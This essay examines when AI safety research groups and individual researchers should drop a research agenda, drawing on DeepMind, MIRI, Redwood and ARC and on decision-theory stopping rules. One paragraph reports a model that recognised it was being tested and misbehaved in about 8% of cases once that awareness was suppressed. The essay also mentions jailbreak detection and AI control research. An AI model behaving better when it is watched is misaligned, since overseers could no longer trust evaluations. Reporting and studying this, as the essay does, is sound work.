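Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which were then one of the field's main hopes for understanding how language models work. The team had plenty of other projects it could turn to.

While a language model processes text, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and approximates each list by adding together a few of them. Researchers hoped each pattern would correspond to one concept, so that they could tell which concepts the model was using.

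The team measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations from a given number of patterns. Its scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the autoencoder useful. Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team then began to ask what it could do with autoencoders that it could not do without them.

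In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of one such test. They tried to detect when a user was asking a model for something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-looking sentence contained. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on others with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

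The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well here because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training examples. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single concept from the autoencoder could not learn the training examples. One based on about 20 concepts could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

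The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its own data. The harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, such as in how often they ended with a bracket, and a detector could have relied on this difference. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could find similar flaws.

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They changed direction because other people had also found sparse autoencoders disappointing for classifying text, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. If sparse autoencoders were a great advance, somebody should by then have found more tasks at which they clearly beat simple methods.

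This is a reasonable way to combine evidence. Suppose someone initially thinks a tool is equally likely to be a great advance or a minor one. Suppose also that a great advance would fail half of all tests, because some wouldn't suit it, and a minor one would fail nine in ten. After one failure, the chance that the tool is a great advance falls from 50% to 36%, which is no reason to abandon a year's work. After four independent failures, it falls to 9%. The real failures were not completely independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both the DeepMind test and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

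In December 2025, about a year and a half after the unproductive months Nanda describes, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now choose problems that mattered for making very capable AI safe. It would judge its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for what the team hopes to do with future ones.

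Its main example came from another company, Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a real conversation. They subtracted the difference while the model was running, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This crude method worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years.

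### Whether DeepMind gave up too early

Several people thought the turn against sparse autoencoders had gone too far. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga called it an overcorrection. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses one of the negative studies, says it is still reasonable for researchers with a promising idea for a more ambitious version of the method to work on it.

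One critic who replied to the announcement had a more basic objection to how the team now chose its work. He argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and a wish to find deep truths, and that almost nobody can say beforehand how such a discovery will be useful. Newton could not have written a theory of change for mechanics before inventing it, and might never have invented it if he had considered only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. The critic also complained that much of AI safety research no longer even tries to solve the whole problem, though he said he mostly meant other parts of the field and that DeepMind's new approach was more principled than theirs.

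Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that some researchers sincerely believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. These researchers did not think the ambitious plan was better, so they had not given up on a plan they preferred.

Much of the disagreement depends on an assumption behind the team's tests. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. That may be true of autoencoders, but not of every ambitious project. A method that could explain a whole network might do no better than a linear probe, and so keep failing proxy tasks, until it was nearly complete.

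The problem for the critics is that a project with no useful intermediate results is very hard to recognise as a failure. In 2024 the team relied on an internal measure instead, and later evidence suggests it was misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an artificial test in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

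Google DeepMind considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not claim it should stop, but says the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with a pragmatic approach. That advice becomes less convincing as more people follow it. If nearly every team turned to practical tasks, one more person attempting the complete explanation could add a great deal, much as Kitcher's tenth scientist does by taking up the neglected method.

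Some critics thought DeepMind should have changed course sooner. One said he had doubted this kind of interpretability for years and that the disappointment was entirely foreseeable. He still thanked Nanda for making the change publicly, when most people do so quietly.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, began a largely secret research push. It hoped to find a new foundation for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the trial-and-error adjustment developers use to train neural networks.

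At the end of 2019, MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

No single experiment had gone against the project. Soares gave its slow pace as part of the reason for not continuing it. He thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon and that alignment was very difficult, so he didn't think an approach that moved too slowly was worth continuing, even if it might eventually succeed. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the work badly.

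This left room for disagreement inside MIRI. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some researchers tried to rescue the project, some moved to other experiments, and others left because the new work would not suit them as well. The leaders could therefore withdraw their own effort without persuading everyone to give up on the idea. Outsiders had not seen most of the research, so they could not contribute much to the decision and can't easily judge whether MIRI stopped too early or too late.

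MIRI was well enough funded to admit that its main project had failed and that it did not yet know what to do instead. It had received more than $6 million during 2020, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. A less established group might have found it much harder to tell its donors the same thing.

MIRI took about three years to give up its research push and then more than two to settle on a different main strategy. Its leaders had lost faith in their own plan but remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives. In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, hoping to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians more willing to discuss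 the danger.

Many readers praised the announcement, but some had doubts. One wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could become good at policy. The same worry applies to almost any group that changes course, because it hired its staff to suit the old plan. Another reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. When a respected organisation says that technical research is unlikely to succeed in time, researchers elsewhere may abandon their agendas for reasons unrelated to their own results.

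MIRI does not seem embarrassed by its failed research. In a later update, it wrote that it should drop any of its characteristic beliefs or strategies that turned out to be wrong, and move on. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee described a push in 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", although it had resulted in essentially nothing. People who can admit that a project failed while still believing it was right to try probably find it easier to stop.

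### Redwood Research

Redwood Research dropped two research directions in about three years. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, describe how they chose those directions and what changed their minds. They are recalling events from several years earlier, and they are harder on themselves than many outsiders would be.

Redwood's first large project was on adversarial training. The team built a classifier to recognise text that described an injury, paid people to find examples that fooled it, and trained it on those examples to make it more reliable. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided that the project had gone well. Shlegeris now thinks they decided too soon, and that it went "kind of surprisingly badly". The first version of the team's paper made the results sound better than they were, and the team published a correction after outside readers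 complained.

He blames this partly on pressure to seem strong and competent. Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work. A young organisation that has to sound successful to recruit may struggle to notice that it is failing, because the people who judge the project also have to promote it.

Redwood then split its effort between more adversarial training and interpretability. Interpretability seemed promising, and Christiano, whom Redwood often consulted, thought the choice reasonable. Redwood also chose it partly because Shlegeris, one of its leaders, thought it would suit his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. He particularly regrets that reason, because this talent turned out not to be what the work most needed.

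Two kinds of evidence changed their minds. One came from causal scrubbing, a method they helped develop for scoring an explanation of a network's behaviour. Roughly, a researcher scrambles whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. When they tested other researchers' explanations, many of which they had thought were good, the scores were poor.

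The other came from Greenblatt's attempt to find out how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this because it was a fairly large part of what the models did, whereas other researchers tended to pick behaviour that looked easy to explain. He read an enormous number of examples and found many small rules, and further rules that corrected them. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the models' choices except by training another model. Most of this work was never published, so other groups could not learn from it.

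In December 2022 Redwood was running a training course on interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the subject deserved so much of their effort. He and Greenblatt also went through the ways interpretability might eventually be useful, and for most of them they found an easier method that didn't require a detailed explanation of the network. By then they had spent about a year on interpretability. They spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where using a model's internals would work better than simpler methods, but the simpler methods often did better. Later that year they settled on AI control, research on preventing harm from AI systems even if the systems are working against their operators.

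Both men now say they probably should not have worked on interpretability at all. But Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected. It now does research that seems achievable but whose benefits depend on a complicated story, and he thinks the field invests too little in new, very ambitious ideas. DeepMind's critics have a similar worry, but Greenblatt helped make Redwood's decision.

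### Why these groups were able to change

Staw's experiments suggest that people find it hardest to abandon a plan they chose themselves. Yet at DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood, the same people who had led the work decided to drop it or cut it back. They could do so without closing their organisations because DeepMind's team belonged to a large company, MIRI had money and several smaller research programmes, and Redwood had staff who could move to another project. In this respect the three organisations were more like the established drug firms than the young ones.

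The organisations also changed direction when they compared their work with something outside it. DeepMind compared its work with a simple rival method, MIRI considered the time it thought was left, and Redwood scored its explanations on a test they could fail. ARC made a smaller change of the same kind in 2025, when it began to compare its estimates with ordinary sampling.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and we know about these three because their leaders wrote or spoke about them. A group that should have changed course but didn't, or that abandoned a good idea without noticing how good it was, has nothing to announce.

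### The praise for closing down

A group with only one project may have to close if it drops that project. The Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP), a small charity that tried to improve how governments spend foreign aid, closed and publicly explained why. The announcement received 538 karma (points from readers' votes) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can.

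*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, published anonymously, argues that praising CEAP for closing may encourage others to quit before they can tell whether their projects will succeed. Influencing aid policy requires expertise and relationships that take years to build. From outside, CEAP seemed to be building both, and it seemed to have closed because it lacked early results. A project with a 20% chance of enormous success will probably look like a failure for its first few years whether or not it eventually succeeds. The piece suggests that the danger might be especially great in fields such as AI safety, but it calls its whole argument tentative and takes no view on whether CEAP itself was right to close.

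Joey from AIM, the organisation whose programme had produced CEAP, replied that people still keep weak projects going for too long. He imagined six charities that had started together. He thought that closing the weakest two after two years and moving their staff and money to the strongest two would do far more good. That would close a third of the charities, about twice AIM's actual closure rate. His argument requires only that the same people and money could do more elsewhere, even if the weakest two would not have failed.

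The author accepted this for money but was less sure about people. Good charities already attract many strong applicants, so a founder who closes her project and joins one may take a job that somebody almost as good would have filled. In that case, she might do more good by looking for new funding and trying to improve her own project, even if her present funder is right to stop paying for it. Joey's estimate that about three-quarters of such founders go on to very valuable work does not settle this, because it doesn't account for how much of that work would have happened without them.

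Neither of them had evidence about how many closed projects would have succeeded, so they can't show whether people quit too soon. The study of drug companies has the same gap. It suggests that young firms stopped too few of their drugs, but it can't show whether established firms dropped good ones, because nobody finished testing the drugs they dropped.

The votes for CEAP's announcement are also hard to interpret, because readers may have been praising the founders for closing or for explaining honestly what had gone wrong. Readers who want to encourage candour without encouraging people to quit could also praise an organisation that is just as honest about a bad year but decides to continue.

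## Signals that it is time to leave, and rules for deciding in advance

DeepMind's interpretability team could compare sparse autoencoders with a linear probe and see which did better. A researcher with private doubts rarely gets evidence that clear. She usually has to rely on weaker signs, such as an argument she has already had several times or a result that is overdue.

The table ranks seven signals by how much each should count towards a researcher's decision to leave. The order is a judgement. The studies behind it covered groups such as theatregoers, students and drug companies, and none followed researchers to see whether those who noticed a signal were right to leave.

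| Signal | What it should prompt | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| She would not join today | Leaving, unless she has something nearly finished | Studies of sunk costs, mostly outside research |
| Promised results do not come | A lower estimate of the agenda's chances | Probability theory, and studies of firms that carried on after poor results |
| She cannot restate the plan after a year | A narrower problem, or leaving | Testimony (Matolcsi) |
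| Arguments go in circles | An end to the argument, then the same choice | Testimony (Matolcsi) |
| The justification keeps getting weaker | A new estimate of what the work is worth | Studies of motivated reasoning, and the history of science |
| She keeps staying "a little longer" | A date | Testimony (Matolcsi and one of his readers) |
| She avoids explaining the work | A conversation | Testimony (Matolcsi), and studies of shame that leave its meaning open |

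### Checking the signals

If a researcher would not join her agenda today, knowing what she now knows, that is a strong sign that she should leave. A careful answer already accounts for the agenda's chances, what she adds to it and what else she could do. But an agenda that isn't worth starting from scratch may still be worth finishing if little work remains, as with Dora's theory, which needed only six more months. She may also just be having a bad week. To check, she can use Dora's test and imagine being handed her notes and half-finished proofs today. If she would turn the project down, and still would a month later, she should look for something else.

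A missed result is the easiest signal for other people to check, and it is evidence about the agenda itself. It can mislead because research runs late even when the idea is sound. A miss should lower a researcher's confidence in the agenda only if a sound agenda would have been more likely to deliver the result than an unsound one.

Results that arrive on time can also mislead a researcher. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, borrows an example from Astro Teller, the head of Alphabet's research laboratory X. Someone wants to teach a monkey to juggle flaming torches while standing on a pedestal. Anyone can build the pedestal, but it is useless unless the monkey learns to juggle. People who find the training too difficult tend to start building pedestals instead of giving up, according to Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie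 Duke*. To check whether her team is doing the same, a researcher can cross out the past year's results that she would have expected even if the agenda were unsound. If nothing is left, she has no evidence of progress on the hard part.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s estimates for random networks could look like work on the easy part of the problem, because random networks have no learned behaviour to explain. In ARC's personal overview of 2026, one of its researchers defends the estimates by saying that the team still learns important lessons each time it builds an estimator for a new kind of network. A doubter at ARC could ask him which of those lessons has helped with a trained network.

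A newcomer's failure to restate the plan to its authors' satisfaction means little after a month. If she still can't do it after a year, either the plan is unclear or she is unlikely to understand it soon, and in both cases she will find it hard to improve the plan. This matters much less if she works on a narrower problem and has good reason to trust others about the rest. The idea she is trying to restate may also have no precise form yet. The same ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so Matolcsi could not have stated it precisely either.

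She can write the plan on one page, give it separately to two of its authors, and ask each to correct any errors. If their corrections agree, she can learn from them and try again. If the corrections contradict each other, the authors have not settled the plan, and she should tell them so. She doesn't need a definition of every term. The ARC researcher admits he can't define "mechanistic", but he can show what it means by estimating, in two different ways, how many of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If she can invent a similar example that the authors accept, she probably understands enough to work on the idea.

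When an argument goes in circles, nobody is learning from it. Someone whose main job is to have that argument has good reason to doubt that she is still useful. This is weaker evidence about the agenda, because people also argue in circles over questions that only an experiment could settle. She can ask everyone involved, herself included, to write down a result that would change their mind. Their answers would give them an experiment to run, but if nobody can name such a result, more talking is unlikely to help.

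An outsider's opinion may also help. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2017) studied 96 competitions for new businesses, some of which privately told entrants how they had ranked. Low-ranked losers might give up more often simply because their businesses were worse, so Howell compared the gap between low-ranked and higher-ranked losers in competitions that revealed rankings with the same gap in those that didn't. Learning that strangers had ranked them low made founders about 26% more likely to abandon the business. A researcher could ask a few people outside her organisation to rank her agenda privately against others they know equally well.

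If the justification for a research agenda keeps getting weaker, the work is probably worth less than the researcher thought when she joined, but she is likely to miss a slow decline unless she keeps a record. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a short guide for managers based on Duke's book *Quit*, recommends that people who set a goal also set dates for reassessing its benefits and drawbacks, because the goal tends to stay fixed while the reasons for it change. Every three months, a researcher could write down what the work is for, how likely it is to succeed and what success would be worth. If her estimates have fallen three times in a row and she has decided to stay each time, she should ask how low they would have to go for her to leave.

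A researcher who keeps staying "a little longer" probably has no condition under which she would leave. Staying another three months can still be right, as it was for Clara, whose experiment had a known end date. To tell the difference, a researcher can look back at the last few times she decided to stay and ask what she expected to happen in the extra time. Matolcsi expected one side to win the argument, but neither did.

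Avoiding the subject comes last among the signals because shame depends heavily on what a researcher thinks other people will say, and those people may be wrong. Matolcsi's friends noticed his avoidance before he gave it any weight. To check, she can explain the work to a friend, write down the first question she can't answer, and take it to a colleague. If the colleague's answer satisfies the friend, she has less to be ashamed of, but if nobody has an answer, the plan has a gap.

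Several signals can have the same cause, and a researcher should count that cause only once. For example, Matolcsi could not restate ARC's plan, argued in circles about it and avoided explaining it, all three largely because he did not understand what a heuristic argument was.

### Kill criteria

A researcher who reads the signals correctly can still put off leaving by waiting for one more. A stopping rule is meant to prevent this by fixing in advance the conditions under which she will leave. Duke calls such conditions "kill criteria".

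Duke takes the idea from poker. According to Wharton, expert Texas Hold'em players abandon about 80% of their hands, while amateurs keep their starting cards more than half the time. Players also decide beforehand when to leave the table, for instance after playing for a certain number of hours or losing a certain amount, such as $2,000 in Duke's example. Someone who has just lost $2,000 and wants to win it back will find it hard to choose a sensible limit.

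Duke recommends that a kill criterion combine a state with a date. Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives her formula as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." She also uses the example of climbers on Mount Everest, who agree on an hour to turn back even if they can see the summit.

A rule for leaving should give a date, so that the researcher doesn't wait indefinitely, and the state the work must have reached by then, so that she doesn't stay just because things feel a little better than they did. A usable rule might be, "If by 30 June we have not explained one trained network well enough to predict its error rate, I will leave."

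### Two missed milestones

Suppose Fiona gives her agenda a 30% chance of being sound. Her team hopes to reach a milestone within six months. She thinks it has a 60% chance of doing so if the agenda is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. She decides to leave if her probability that the agenda is sound falls below 10%.

The team misses the milestone. The chance of a miss was 40% if the agenda is sound and 90% if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule her credence is now

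(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.12 ÷ 0.75 = 16%.

That is above 10%, so she stays. The team sets a second milestone that is equally difficult, and misses that too. Her credence falls to

(0.16 × 0.40) ÷ (0.16 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.90) = 0.064 ÷ 0.82 = 7.8%,

and she leaves. If the team had reached the first milestone, her credence would have risen to 72%.

All this depends on her two guesses about the milestone. If even a sound agenda had a 30% chance of reaching it in time, two misses would lower her credence only to about 21%. She therefore has to write the guesses down before she knows the result, because afterwards she could easily persuade herself that nobody should have expected the milestone so soon. The second calculation also treats the two misses as separate pieces of evidence. If the team missed both because the same person was ill all year, they are closer to one piece.

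She also needs a reason for the 10%. Suppose she does 10 units of good a month if the agenda is sound and none if it isn't, and would do 2 units a month in another job. If no more evidence is coming, she should leave at any credence below 20%, because 20% of 10 units is 2. But if another milestone is due, it may be worth staying for it at a lower credence, since success could change her mind.

If she has 26 months of work left after the second miss and the next result is six months away, she should stop waiting if her credence is below 10%. At exactly 10%, she would do 1 unit a month while she waited, instead of 2 in the other job, so she would lose 6 units. The team would have a 15% chance of reaching the milestone, which would raise her credence to 40%. She would then average 4 units a month for the remaining 20 months, 40 units more than in the other job. A 15% chance of gaining 40 units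 is worth 6 units, which equals the loss from waiting.

At a credence of 7.8%, she would give up 7.3 units by waiting, for an expected gain of 3.8. She was right to stay after the first miss, when her credence was 16% and she had six more months ahead of her, because waiting then meant giving up only 2.4 units for an expected gain of 15.6.

### When no result would change the choice

If Fiona ignored her rule and the team missed a third milestone, her credence would fall to 3.6%. Reaching the next one would then raise it to only about 18%. That is still below 20%, so she would leave whether or not the team reached it, and she would gain nothing by waiting to find out. With her figures, this is true whenever her credence is below 4%.

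The same thing can happen to someone confident. If Fiona's credence were 50%, one miss would lower it to 31%. She would stay whatever the result, so she would have no reason to wait for it before deciding.

Anyone waiting for a result can ask what they would do if it were good and what they would do if it were bad. Matolcsi might have asked this before each new conversation with Christiano and Xu. By his account in *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, he never really understood their answers, so by the spring of 2024 no answer, convincing or not, was likely to settle the matter for him.

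### Who should set the rule

Experiments give mixed support for such rules. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project was failing. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge people by how they made the decision rather than by its result.

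Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that senior executives had a strong bias towards carrying on with a failing new product. The bias did not shrink much when the executives had better information, or when they committed at launch to a rule they had written themselves. Committing them to a rule that was already laid down helped more, and bringing in a new person to make the final decision helped slightly more than that, but no method removed the bias completely.

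Perhaps the executives wrote themselves lenient rules, or found reasons why their rules did not apply. A researcher could easily do either, since only she would know. Duke suggests asking a mentor to act as a "quitting coach" who holds a person to the rule. Fiona's coach should have no stake in the agenda. Fiona could give the coach her figures at the start and let the coach decide at the deadline whether the team had reached the milestone. She could still overrule the coach, but she would have to explain why to someone who remembered what she had said.

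### Founders who learned to test their ideas

The best evidence that it helps to state a theory and test it comes from people starting businesses. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both groups had ten training sessions on how to get feedback from customers and judge whether an idea was feasible. Only one group learned to treat the idea as a theory, by writing down why it should work and deriving predictions that could turn out false. These founders also learned to set clear thresholds for deciding whether the evidence supported a prediction, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial.

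One of the trained start-ups wanted to rent electric scooters to students in Milan. INSEAD Knowledge's *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?*, an article by one of the researchers, describes how the founders asked 600 students to try one of ten scooter models. Most of the students thought public transport was cheaper and just as convenient. The founders turned to young professionals instead, and later expanded to three more cities. The testing delayed their launch by two years. The researcher helped design the training and chose a success story, but the example illustrates the training's purpose.

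In the trained group, 24 start-ups gave up, compared with 20 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More trained founders switched ideas, although published figures differ. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that 49% did so at least once, against 21% of the others, while INSEAD Knowledge reports 19 changes against 11. The trained group's average revenue was €7,800, against €900 for the other group.

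*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones, covering 759 firms in total. The table shows how much more often the trained firms gave up and how much more revenue they earned on average.

| Trial | Firms | Extra share giving up (percentage points) | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 | €10,799 |
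| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 | €1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 | €3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 | €12,228 |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 | €6,999 |

About a third of all the firms gave up during the study, so a difference of 9.8 points is substantial, and unlikely to be due to chance. The trained firms also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. Unlike in the first trial, they did not change direction more often overall. They were 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one major change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The training seems to have discouraged founders from repeatedly changing their plans.

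The evidence about revenue is weaker. Many of the firms earned nothing, and one earned almost €1.5 million. The difference between trained and untrained firms was statistically significant on its own only in Turin. A later INSEAD Knowledge article reports that among the top quarter of earners, trained firms made about €28,000 more than untrained ones. Spread across all the trained firms, that is about €7,000 each, so the gains of a minority could account for the whole average difference.

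Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. A founder goes ahead with an idea if she thinks its chance of success is above some threshold. If not, she switches to her next idea, provided she expects that one to pass, and otherwise gives up. The training might have made founders more sceptical, which would raise the threshold and make them give up more often. It might also have made them better at finding good ideas early, which would make them give up less often. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and the same two effects could also have explained a fall in the number giving up.

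They also count giving up as a good outcome, because it saves time and money for something better. But nobody carried on with the abandoned ideas to find out whether they were bad. The follow-up lasted at most 16 months, and nine in London, which is too short to judge an idea that takes years to pay off. Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal list several further trials of the same approach in *The Theory-Based View and Strategic Pivots* (2024), and say that together the trials show founders ending low-value ideas earlier.

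It is unclear how much of this applies to researchers. A founder can get opinions from 600 customers within a few weeks, and revenue eventually gives her a rough measure of success. Someone working on a long theoretical agenda may have neither. In the first trial, a third of the founders had not begun to develop their ideas, so they had little to give up. Researchers also already learn to test hypotheses in their work, so the training might add less. But people who regularly test hypotheses about networks may never have written down a hypothesis about whether their agenda will work.

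### What would count as failure at ARC

ARC has recently come closer to doing this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is now making a "specific and falsifiable" technical bet, and that if the bet fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

A year without clear signs of failure would therefore be mildly good news. Christiano doesn't put a number on "significant", but suppose there is a 40% chance that a failure would show within a year. If it had not, his estimate of a 10% chance of success should have risen to

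0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 16%.

The Alignment Research Center's overview describes failure more specifically. It says ARC has yet to fully understand a single non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate. It adds that good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

One of the puzzles he has in mind is a circuit made of random reversible steps that turns out to return every input unchanged. A three-bit circuit has eight possible inputs, which can be rearranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, and only one of these leaves them all in place. With more bits, the chance of this happening quickly becomes tiny. If a random-looking circuit still returns every input unchanged, ARC believes there must be a reason that someone could find and write down.

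Christiano has given a period but hasn't said what result would count as failure, while his colleague has named the result but no period. Someone at ARC who doubts the agenda could combine them into a stopping rule: "If ARC still doesn't fully understand one such example twelve months after Christiano's post, I will leave." Neither man has said that ARC would stop in that case, and ARC might be right to continue, but she can still use the rule for her own decision.

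Success would not show that the whole plan works. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on how to deal with real-world data or on what exactly a model should be aligned to, and it won't be able to test its ideas about the latter for years. Christiano says ARC has left some later steps alone because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main difficulty. If he is right, ARC is working on the hardest part first.

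### What to do, and in what order

A researcher should start by trying alternatives while she still has her job. Fiona's threshold depended on the 2 units a month she could do elsewhere, which is a guess until she has tried something else. Matolcsi began by reading in the afternoons, but a small project in another area would teach a researcher more about whether she is good at the work and likes it. Matolcsi suggested that beginners repeat well-known experiments, and a commenter who had seen many projects on the MATS training programme estimated that a strong participant could finish two to five of these during the programme. A researcher with a full-time job might manage one, if her employer allows it.

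Then she should raise her doubts openly. Her colleagues may know of a result due in the next few months that would tell her a lot, and they can estimate how likely it is if the agenda is sound. That gives her the state and one of the probabilities she needs for her rule. They may also have a narrower problem that suits her better. If annoying her employer would be too risky, she can ask what would count as failure without saying how sceptical she is. Simonson and Staw's findings suggest that leaders can make it easier for people to answer honestly by promising that a bad result won't count against them.

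Next she should set the date and give the rule to her coach. Until then, she should work on the agenda as well as she can, because if she works half-heartedly and the team misses its milestone, she won't know whether the cause was the agenda or her lack of effort. If something unrelated causes a delay, she and the coach can agree on one extension, with a new date, before they know the result.

A researcher who leaves should write up her reasons, ideally starting before her last day, while she remembers the details and her colleagues can correct her mistakes. She should say which parts of the plan she never understood, so that readers don't mistake her confusion for a refutation. She should include the probabilities she wrote down at the start, the results that followed and what would have persuaded her to stay. Readers who would have chosen different probabilities can then substitute their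 own.
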